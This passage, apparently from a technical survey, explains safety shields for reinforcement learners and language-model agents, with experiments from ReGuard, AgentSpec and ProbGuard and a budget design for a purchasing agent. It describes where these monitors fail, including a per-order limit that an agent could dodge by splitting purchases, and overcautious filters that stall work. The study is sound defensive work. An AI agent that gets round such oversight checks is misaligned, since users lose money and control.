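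The ranges narrow as data accumulate, and their width determines how much the shield permits. When the drone reaches its second passage with a budget of 20 per cent, a shield that has the exact probabilities allows the shortcut. Suppose instead that the shield has only test results for the shortcut and the landing, and that exactly a tenth of the tests of each manoeuvre failed. The table uses the standard 95 per cent range for each probability.

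| Tests of each manoeuvre | Range for the failure rate | Worst case, detour | Worst case, shortcut | How often the drone may take the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3–44.5% | 44.5% | 69.2% | no shield possible |
| 100 | 4.9–17.6% | 17.6% | 32.1% | 16% of the time |
| 1,000 | 8.2–12.0% | 12.0% | 22.6% | 75% of the time |
| 20,000 | 9.6–10.4% | 10.4% | 19.8% | always |

With ten tests, even the detour might exceed the budget, so no choice is acceptable. With 100 or 1,000 tests, the drone may choose the shortcut at random, with a probability low enough to keep the worst-case average within the budget.

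Outcomes that never occurred in the tests need separate treatment. A hundred flights without a sudden downdraught do not prove that downdraughts are impossible. The designer must either know which outcomes can occur, or assume a minimum probability for every possible outcome and collect enough data to rule out having missed one.

Unlike the two conformal methods, this shield limits the probability of failure over a whole run. The limit holds if all the true probabilities lie in their ranges, and the designer chooses how confident to be that they do. To be 95 per cent confident in all the ranges together, the designer must make each one wider than in the table. The guarantee also assumes that the shield observes the state correctly and that the probabilities don't change after the tests.

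Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with shields built on simple estimates in six simulated tasks, including two versions of Pac-Man, using 10 to 20,000 samples per action. Controllers with shields built on simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when the number of samples was low or moderate. Controllers with robust shields met that level wherever the shields could be built, although each check of a trained controller covered only 15 runs. With few samples, controllers with robust shields earned less, and in the slippery version of Pac-Man the ranges were at first too wide to build a robust shield.

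## What does a shield do to learning and performance?

In the Pac-Man tests, robust shields built from few samples lowered the controller's reward. A shield can also raise the reward, because a learner that doesn't crash spends more of its training on the task. The net effect depends on how much safe behaviour the shield blocks and on what the learning algorithm records when the shield overrides the controller's action.

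*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) traces shielding to a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues, in which the shield removes unsafe actions and the learner chooses from the rest. According to Könighofer and colleagues, early applications were in computer games, with robots and cars following only recently.

### What the learning algorithm records

Suppose the car's controller outputs a command to accelerate near the wall and the shield brakes instead. The learning algorithm stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, so the designer has to decide whether to store accelerating or braking as the action.

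| Design | What goes into the record | Lesson about accelerating near the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Shield offers only safe actions | the safe action chosen | none |
| Shield replaces, request recorded | "accelerate", with the result of braking | it is harmless |
| Shield replaces, replacement recorded | "brake", with the result of braking | none |
| The same, with a penalty | also a negative reward for "accelerate" | it is bad |

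Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield chose, because otherwise the learner credits one action with the effects of another. Even so, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* warns that corrected actions can bias the learning signal. Many algorithms assume that the recorded actions came from the current policy, which isn't true when the shield replaces one.

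Recording the original request is consistent as long as the shield stays on, because the shield then acts as part of the environment. In that environment, a request to accelerate near the wall ends in a safe stop.

### Before or after training

Adding a shield after training is convenient because it works with a finished controller, but the controller may have learned a plan that the shield forbids. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared shielding during and after training, repeating each training run ten times. Controllers trained under the shield learned a near-optimal strategy within its limits, while a shield added later could interfere badly with a strategy that relied on unsafe actions. Controllers with no shield performed best on the task when the penalty for violations was small, but they broke the safety rule. Larger penalties made them safer but did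 not guarantee safety.

Training under the shield does not always help. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two snakes compete to eat their own apples first without colliding. One learner had a single input, the distance to the next apple. With the shield on, it won 96 of 100 games if it had also trained with the shield, and 54 if it had not. A deep network with a view of the whole board, tested on a different map, won 906 of 1,000 games after shielded training and 913 after unshielded training. The simple learner probably did worse after unshielded training because it had no input that could explain its crashes, so the penalties distorted its estimates of the value of chasing apples. The network could learn to avoid collisions without the shield.

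The 2026 grid-world experiments in *Easy-to-Use Shielding* mostly favour training with a shield. On the slippery grid with lava, shields with thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent both led to high reward early in training. In a second environment, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a patrolling opponent. The shield had a threshold of zero and assumed that the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent soon reached the goal reliably. The unshielded agent never learned to evade the opponent, so its reward stayed low and the number of catches kept rising.

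These results are averages over five runs on small tasks where the shield had an exact model. In a similar test by Könighofer and colleagues, a second drone tried to collide with the first. The unshielded learner did eventually earn about as much reward as the shielded one, but it took far longer and crashed many times before then.

### Can a shielded learner still find the best safe policy?

Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can, provided the filter is perfect in the sense defined in the opening section. They measure performance by the discounted return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, in which later rewards count for less. If training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered environment, and the same filter stays on afterwards, then

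$$V_{\text{filtered}}(s) \ \ge\ V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) - \varepsilon$$

where $V^*_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the best return from state $s$ of any policy that never fails. The main idea takes two steps:

1. Whatever the controller requests, the filter sends out only safe actions. The controller and filter together are therefore a safe policy and cannot earn more than the best one.
2. The best safe policy requests only safe actions, which the filter passes unchanged. It therefore earns as much with the filter as without it, so the best return in the filtered environment is at least $V^*_{\text{safe}}$.

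The theorem assumes that every run starts in the viability kernel, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter never change. Under the theorem, a learning algorithm keeps the convergence guarantees it already has but gains no new ones, so a deep network that gets stuck at a mediocre policy without a filter may also get stuck with one.

The assumption of a perfect filter is the one most likely to fail in practice. An overcautious filter invalidates the second step, because it may change actions that the best safe policy requests. At the level crossing in an earlier section, two of the three backup filters never let the car cross at town speeds, so training under them could not teach it to. A filter with gaps invalidates the first step. If the brakes wear out or an engineer updates the filter, the learner faces a new environment and may have to adapt its policy.

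The comparison is also only with policies that never fail. If the task rewards risk, an unshielded controller can earn more.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with more than 40 sensor readings, too many for an exact filter. They trained one network to estimate safety and another to act as the backup. A filter that simulated the backup before each action had no violations in five training runs on either of two tasks. A filter that used only the safety estimate had some violations, but fewer than either of the two methods without a filter. The filtered controllers' returns were at least as high as the others'. In a task that rewarded fast circling close to walls, the simulation-based filter got a clearly higher return than any alternative. The car could always make itself safe by stopping, so a good filter was easier to build than it would be for an aircraft.

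### Taking the shield away

The theorem covers the controller and filter together, not the controller alone. Near the wall, the filter makes the system brake whether the controller requests acceleration or braking, so both requests earn the same reward. Training therefore does not teach the controller to request braking there.

The Snake study measured the consequences by running each deep network for 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without.

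| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, 1% threshold, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield, 50% threshold, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All four networks did about equally well with the shield on, but the network that had trained without a shield was clearly the best when it was off. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) likewise reports that a controller trained for a shielded system was still unsafe without the shield at the end of training. If a shield fails, a controller trained with it could therefore be more dangerous than one that had learned from its own crashes.

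In theory, penalizing blocked requests solves this without changing which safe policy is best. That policy never triggers a perfect filter, so it is never penalized, while every policy that keeps making unsafe requests loses reward. In the Snake test, penalties helped but did not close the gap. The study suggests this is because the penalty falls on a move that could lead to a crash later, which makes the danger harder to learn than an actual collision. Phan and colleagues, whose insulin pump example appeared earlier, also retrain the controller on its rejected commands and report that this made it safer without greatly reducing its performance.

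Another approach is to phase the shield out gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that agents became too dependent on a shield that was later switched off suddenly. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent gradually experiences the consequences of its own unsafe actions. This suits tasks where a violation does little harm, such as driving in a simulator, but not training a real car, which could crash.

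### Learning the shield's model from data

A shield needs a model, and often the only data for building one comes from the learner's own exploration. If the shield blocks an action because too little is known about it, the learner can't collect more data on that action. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) therefore treats unknown actions as unsafe only in the final shield, after training.

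*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the engineer knows the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. The method estimates a range for each probability and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield does not check the random actions that the learner takes in 5 per cent of steps, which makes training less safe. But when random actions also had to obey the shield, the learner stopped trying new actions once it had one permitted route, and it missed better routes in two of the five simulated tasks.

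The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times. In most tasks, the learned shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield with the true probabilities. In three tasks the reward dropped after a shield update and then recovered as the policy adapted. In an aircraft task, the shield was meant to keep the risk to at most 5 per cent, but the final policy failed in 8.3 per cent of episodes. The learner had found a mediocre route early, and the shield kept it there because its risk estimates were even higher for unexplored routes.

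For continuous systems, Goodall's method learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, the statistical models that the quadrotor shield used. The engineer must supply a backup controller and a set of states that the system never leaves under that controller. The method allowed some violations early in training, while the model was still inaccurate, but none in the final tests on ten tasks. In one obstacle course, the shielded controller earned 22.9 points on average. A method that only limited the average amount of damage earned 34.2 but violated the safety rule in every run.

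A fixed dataset avoids risky exploration altogether. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start with records of an existing policy and look for a better one. For an action that occurs $N$ times in the data, they estimate each outcome's probability with a margin of

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the margin is too small. With $\delta = 0.001$, ten examples give a margin of 62 percentage points and 1,000 examples give 6. Like the earlier robust shields, this one therefore blocks most actions that are rare in the data and could end badly.

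With little data, shielded learning generally did better than unshielded learning on four benchmarks, each repeated 1,000 times. The difference was largest in a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, where the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, neither kind of policy reached the goal when trained on small datasets, but the shielded policies stayed out of the holes while the unshielded ones took unsafe actions. With enough data, both approaches had similar returns.

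### Stalling, switching and computing time

A safe policy can also score well without making progress on its task. In Goodall's tests, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward and earned a point for every time step in which it stayed upright. The shield intervened at all 1,000 steps, and the robot scored 1,000 points. The learned controller contributed nothing, because the set of states from which the linear backup controller could recover was too small to allow hopping.

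The smallest possible correction can cause stalling too. Suppose a robot touching a wall requests 3 metres per second straight into it. Standing still differs from that request by less than any movement along the wall does, so the filter stops the robot. Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Triggered Search*, add a charge for changes in speed. If the request is a speed $v$ into the wall and the filter considers a speed $w$ along it, the total cost is

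$$v^2 + w^2 + (w - v)^2$$

For $v = 3$, the objective is 18 if the robot stands still and reaches its minimum of 13.5 if the robot moves along the wall at 1.5 metres per second. The robot therefore keeps moving and may get around the obstacle. In a test on a simulated robot arm, the full method raised the share of runs that reached the target without a violation from 8.5 to 50.2 per cent. Violations still occurred in 38 per cent of runs because the filter relies on a learned estimate of risk.

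Abrupt switching between controllers is mainly a problem for shields added after training. If a drone has learned to fly 1 metre from a wall and a shield then keeps it 2 metres away, the drone will repeatedly head for the wall and get pushed back. Oh et al. note that earlier studies found such oscillations when the controller had no information about the shield. Training with the shield on can remove the oscillations, but only if jerky motion reduces the controller's reward.

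Computing time limits how far a shield can look ahead. The Snake shield worked out its next decision while the snake was moving down a corridor. A look-ahead of 17 steps always took less than a second, 20 steps took up to about three seconds, and nearly 30 steps could take minutes. A shield can save time by searching for an alternative only when the requested plan fails the safety check. Deng and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because a full search would return a safe request unchanged. In 1,968 pairs of runs, the actions were identical and the controller took 18 to 70 per cent less time.

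### How much a more permissive shield helps

Many of these drawbacks arise because the shield blocks too much. Könighofer and colleagues trained a delivery drone in a simulated city where the wind could push it off course. A shield that allowed no risk sent it on a long detour around a building. Shields with thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent let it fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than the unshielded drone. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with these two shields than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

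Permissiveness can have drawbacks. In the Snake test, the looser shield left the network slightly more dependent on shielding than the strict one did, perhaps because the network received fewer penalties. Permissiveness can also require more computing time, as it does with gatekeeper.

A looser shield can also be less safe. In one task from the adaptive shielding study, an agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The shield limits the estimated risk over a chosen number of future steps, so a shorter look-ahead makes the shield looser.

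| Look-ahead | Average reward | Episodes with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 24.6 | 47.1% |
| 25 steps | 22.2 | 21.5% |
| 50 steps | 19.4 | 13.2% |
| 100 steps | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 1.2 | 1.5% |

An agent without a shield earned a reward of 30.4 but failed in 99.2 per cent of episodes. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.9 and failed in 4.5 per cent of episodes, which was much more reward than with the learned shield at a similar level of risk. More than half of the reward lost with the learned shield at 100 steps therefore came from an inaccurate model, and better data could recover it without giving up much safety.

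## Can graded shields govern language-model agents?

A **language-model agent** outputs text rather than the steering, thrust or insulin commands of the controllers discussed so far. It is a program that uses a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, to write messages, run code or place orders on someone's behalf. It acts mostly through **tool calls**, which are structured requests to other software, such as "transfer 100 dollars to Bob". Nobody has proved such an agent safe, so it is an obvious candidate for a shield.

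### From steering commands to tool calls

| | Car | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | distance, speed | money spent, open orders, cancellation deadlines, approvals, the conversation so far |
| Action | acceleration | a tool call or a message |
| Failure | collision | overspending, paying the wrong person |
| Backup | full braking | cancel, ask the user or pause |
| Dynamics | laws of motion | shop terms, software, other people's reactions |

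Graded shields suit language-model agents well when a rule concerns amounts, names and dates. A tool call has named fields that a program can read, and the shield can usually hold the call while it checks them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules. It must not transfer more than a fixed sum to any recipient in a day, send anything after the user revokes access, or email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the first two rules exactly, using a counter for the first and a stored flag for the second.

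Ray also proves which rules a shield can enforce without blocking any permitted behaviour, provided all the facts the shield relies on are correct. Every violation must become final at a definite step, and the shield must have enough memory to detect that step. A shield can enforce "no payment without prior confirmation" this way, but not "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it has to release the payment before it can determine whether the confirmation will come, and it cannot take the payment back.

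The third rule is harder, because whether an email contains personal information depends on its meaning. The shield needs a judge, typically another language model, which will miss some violations and raise some false alarms. Much of the state is also hidden. For example, the agent can't tell from a web page whether the seller is honest. And no agreed equation describes how a person will react to a message, so nobody can compute a viability kernel for a conversation as they can for a car.

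Ray points out that blocking a call changes what the agent proposes next, so even good test data from an agent running without a shield may not predict how the agent and shield will behave together.

### Judging an output by where it leads

Most guardrails for language models classify a single output as acceptable or not. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that a single output is the wrong unit to judge. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot suggests putting the food in a bowl and microwaving it. The words themselves are harmless, but the child may pick a metal bowl, so a safe answer specifies a microwave-safe one. The first answer is like coasting towards a wall, because nothing has gone wrong yet and the outcome depends on what happens next.

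One proposal separates a person's values, which the system should try to promote, from their needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, which it must never violate. The needs define the failure set. The system then plays a game against an imagined user who does the most damaging thing within a predicted range of behaviour, which the designer has to choose. If the range includes everything a person could do, hardly any advice counts as safe, but if it is too narrow, a real user may act outside it.

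Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem extends the usual guarantee to this setting. If the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback policy can keep the interaction safe, and the first state passes the check, then the filtered system stays out of the failure set whatever the main model proposes, for all user behaviour in the range. However, the failure set contains only situations that the AI's internal state represents as possible failures. If the chatbot's internal state doesn't represent the possibility that the bowl is metal, the microwave can catch fire even though the theorem holds. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

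### A guardrail that learns to recover

Pandya, Bland and colleagues built such a filter, ReGuard, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, published in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. A monitor estimates the worst future margin after a proposed action, and a fallback policy picks the action with the best estimate. If the estimate for the main agent's action is zero or less, the fallback acts instead.

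Both parts come from one small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A language model normally gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score for how well it fits. Training turns these scores into safety values:

1. A simulator describes the situation in text, and the model answers.
2. The simulator carries out the answer and returns the new margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.
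3. The algorithm uses this margin to update the answer's score, much as for the learned value functions described earlier.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), the longer version of the paper, adds that only the token that ends an answer receives a new margin, because the world doesn't change in the middle of a sentence. It also restricts the model to tokens that are likely under the original language model, because training for safety alone otherwise tends to produce gibberish.

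A simulated car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles, and the agent can only steer left, steer right or go straight. In the first test, each system drove the whole way by itself.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference filter with the true position and heading | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step training, labels from the reference filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
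| One-step training, labels from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Three other untrained language models reached the goal in 22 to 23 per cent of runs. These are all older models, and newer ones may do much better.

This is the only domain with a reference filter close to the best possible one, and even that reference came from reinforcement learning. The car has only three state variables, so a grid solver could have established how many of the reference filter's failures were unavoidable. ReGuard's judgments about which states were still safe matched the reference's almost perfectly. But it overestimated its own fallback, flagging only 56 per cent of the proposed actions after which that fallback would have failed.

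In a second test, ReGuard shielded three other language models, the largest with eight times as many parameters, without retraining. It gave the highest success rate for all three. The main competitor was LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, retrained to detect actions that cause a crash in the next step. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm. Runs that end early don't reach the goal, so its success rate was no better than the unshielded models'. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, because the classifier raised the alarm when the crash was already unavoidable.

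In the shopping task, the agent has to bring a cart under a $50 budget before an automatic checkout. In the paper's example, the cart holds seven items worth $469.89, and there is time to remove five. An unshielded Llama model removed items costing $68.50, $23.95, $14.47, $34.00 and $209.99, in that order, leaving $118.98 in the cart at checkout.

After two removals, the agent could still have finished at $31.46. The third removed the $14.47 item, which raised the lowest possible total to $34.00 + $16.99 = $50.99, 99 cents over the limit. A check of the cart total would not have caught this, because the total fell at every step.

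ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did the untrained GPT-4o. The Llama models succeeded with four or five. Success depends on the final total, not on a learned benchmark, but eight carts is a very small sample.

In the third domain, driver assistance, the agent can only advise a driver played by another language model. With ReGuard as a shield, the share of successful runs rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent for an ordinary driver and from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent for one who follows only urgent-sounding advice. ReGuard intervened in 62 and 72 per cent of steps, respectively. The reference filter supplied the correct steering direction in advance, so the test measures how well ReGuard persuades a simulated driver, not whether it can work out the safe action, and real drivers may react differently.

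The longer version states that the guardrail has no formal guarantee. Training also needs a simulator that reports the real consequences of each action, which Pandya and colleagues note is unavailable for many uses of agents. Training the guardrail for driving took 66 hours on one graphics card, compared with one hour for the filter that had the true state. Training it for shopping took 150 hours.

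### Written rules

A designer can avoid training by writing the rules down. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for this. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. For instance, when the agent is about to make a transfer to someone who is not a family member, the system asks the user first. Other possible responses are stopping, carrying out a prepared action or making the language model reconsider.

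In a household simulation, the unshielded agent carried out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop, up to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the category. With the rules, it carried out none, while its success rate on harmless tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. In eight driving scenarios that had led to traffic violations, the rules prevented all the violations. Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

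For agents that write code, the paper reports that the rules caught over 90 per cent of risky programs. Its table shows that the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79 per cent. The share rises to 91 per cent without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. Reviewers then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the rules would probably miss unfamiliar dangers more often.

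Rules written by OpenAI's o1 language model were weaker, catching 87 per cent of the risky code and preventing violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One rule banned all pouring, even for watering plants. Another did not prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on the stove.

### Predicted probabilities

A rule that checks the next action can intervene too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; previously named Pro2Guard) gives the example of a household robot that may not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each step of fetching a parcel from the porch is harmless by itself, but together the steps could keep the robot away for too long.

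ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often the agent moved from one combination of these facts to another in 30 recorded runs, and uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold $\theta$, it either stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions.

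| Household agent | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.3$ | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.7$ | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent preserves far more of its usefulness than stopping it, but the agent may ignore the warning. AgentSpec's figures for household tasks look better than those in any row here, though the two papers measured different things. AgentSpec's tests used separate sets of dangerous and harmless instructions.

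Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the monitor on a driving system that does not use a language model. At $\theta = 0.3$, it raised no false alarms and warned of violations 0.01 to 16 seconds ahead. At $\theta = 0.7$, the longest warning grew to 39 seconds, but the monitor raised a false alarm in every safe test scenario.

ProbGuard estimates the probability of staying safe if the agent behaves as it usually does, whereas the risk used in earlier sections assumes that the controller acts as safely as possible from now on. If the robot tends to forget the stove, ProbGuard's estimate may be 30 per cent, even though switching the stove off would remove the danger completely. A low value is therefore a good reason to intervene, but the danger may still be avoidable. A high value is only weak evidence that a new version of the agent will be safe. The estimates are also rough, and certifying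 them to within 10 percentage points would take at least 530 recorded runs for the household tasks.

Other systems ask a language model to predict the consequences of each action. *DreamGuard* (2026) reports that its learned predictor intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 per cent of unsafe long runs. That figure measures timing, not whether the task then ended well. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the general approach with four models. In digital office tasks, all four complied with the rules more often when a prediction could block an action, with gains of 3 to 10 points out of 100. But three completed less of their work, and the agents used about six times as many tokens. In household tasks, the share of runs that ended in confirmed safe success rose for only one model. Some of the benefit remained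 even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, which suggests that part of it comes just from making the agent think again.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that monitors such as AgentSpec and ProbGuard guarantee safety for only one step or a short horizon. It adds that blocking individual unsafe actions does not ensure that the whole task ends safely.

### A purchasing agent with three levels

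Suppose a user gives a purchasing agent 500 dollars for the month. Let $P$ be the total the user would be charged this month if the agent did nothing more from now on. It includes money already paid, open orders and trial subscriptions that are about to become paid ones. The shield applies three rules:

1. The agent may browse, compare prices and fill a cart freely. It may also place orders that it can cancel at no cost, as long as $P$ stays within $100.
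2. An order that would take $P$ above $100 needs the user's confirmation, and no order may take it above $500.
3. A payment that nobody can reverse needs the user's approval for that payee and amount, however small it is.

The normal set is then $P \le 100$, and the cautionary band runs from there to 500.

Because $P$ is a running total, the agent cannot avoid the second rule by splitting a purchase. If the limit were instead $100 per order, the agent could place six $80 orders without asking.

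The conditions for a sound grading from an earlier section mostly hold. The shield checks every order before releasing it, so the agent cannot jump across the band between checks, provided the shield uses the final price with tax and delivery and handles orders one at a time. If it handled them concurrently, $P$ were 400, and two copies of the agent each placed a confirmed order for $80 at once, both could pass the check and bring the total to $560.

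The agent is less certain to return to the normal set, because $P$ falls only after a refund or cancellation, or when a new month starts. Until then, the agent has to ask the user about every further order. If the user doesn't answer, it stays safe but can't make progress. The shield should be slower to loosen its limits than to tighten them, for instance by counting a refund only once the money has arrived.

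Every state in the band also needs at least one safe action, and pausing may not be one, because real commitments can come due while the agent waits. In Ray's basic model, by contrast, blocking is always a safe default because only the agent's own actions can break a rule. Suppose the agent holds two hotel rooms at $300 each while the user decides between them. Both bookings are free to cancel until 18:00, when the hotels charge the card. The user hasn't paid anything yet, but $P$ is already 600. If the agent pauses at 17:00 to ask a question and the user replies at 19:00, the charges will have used up the budget. If a cancellation takes five minutes, the state is doomed from 17:55.

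The three rules prevent this by blocking the second booking. If prices and terms don't change, pausing while $P$ is at most 500 keeps the user within budget, by the definition of $P$. A more permissive shield could allow both bookings and use automatic cancellation as its backup, but the cancellation would have to work even if the agent had crashed.

In that design, the third rule can cause a failure. If cancelling costs a non-refundable $20, the fee is an irreversible payment and needs approval. If the user is asleep, the hotels charge $600 before the shield gets that approval, although paying the fee would have reduced the total to $320. The rule therefore needs an exception for payments that lower $P$.

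Pausing is also unsafe if the user depends on the purchase. An agent that reorders a medicine can stay within budget and still let the supply run out. The designer then has to include the remaining supply in the state and count running out as a failure. The backup has to be an order approved in advance or a person who will place one.

None of these checks would detect that the agent had ordered the wrong medicine. If the shield had a prescription, it could compare the product code with it. For a request like "something nice for my mother", it would have to rely on the user or a fallible judge to assess the order.
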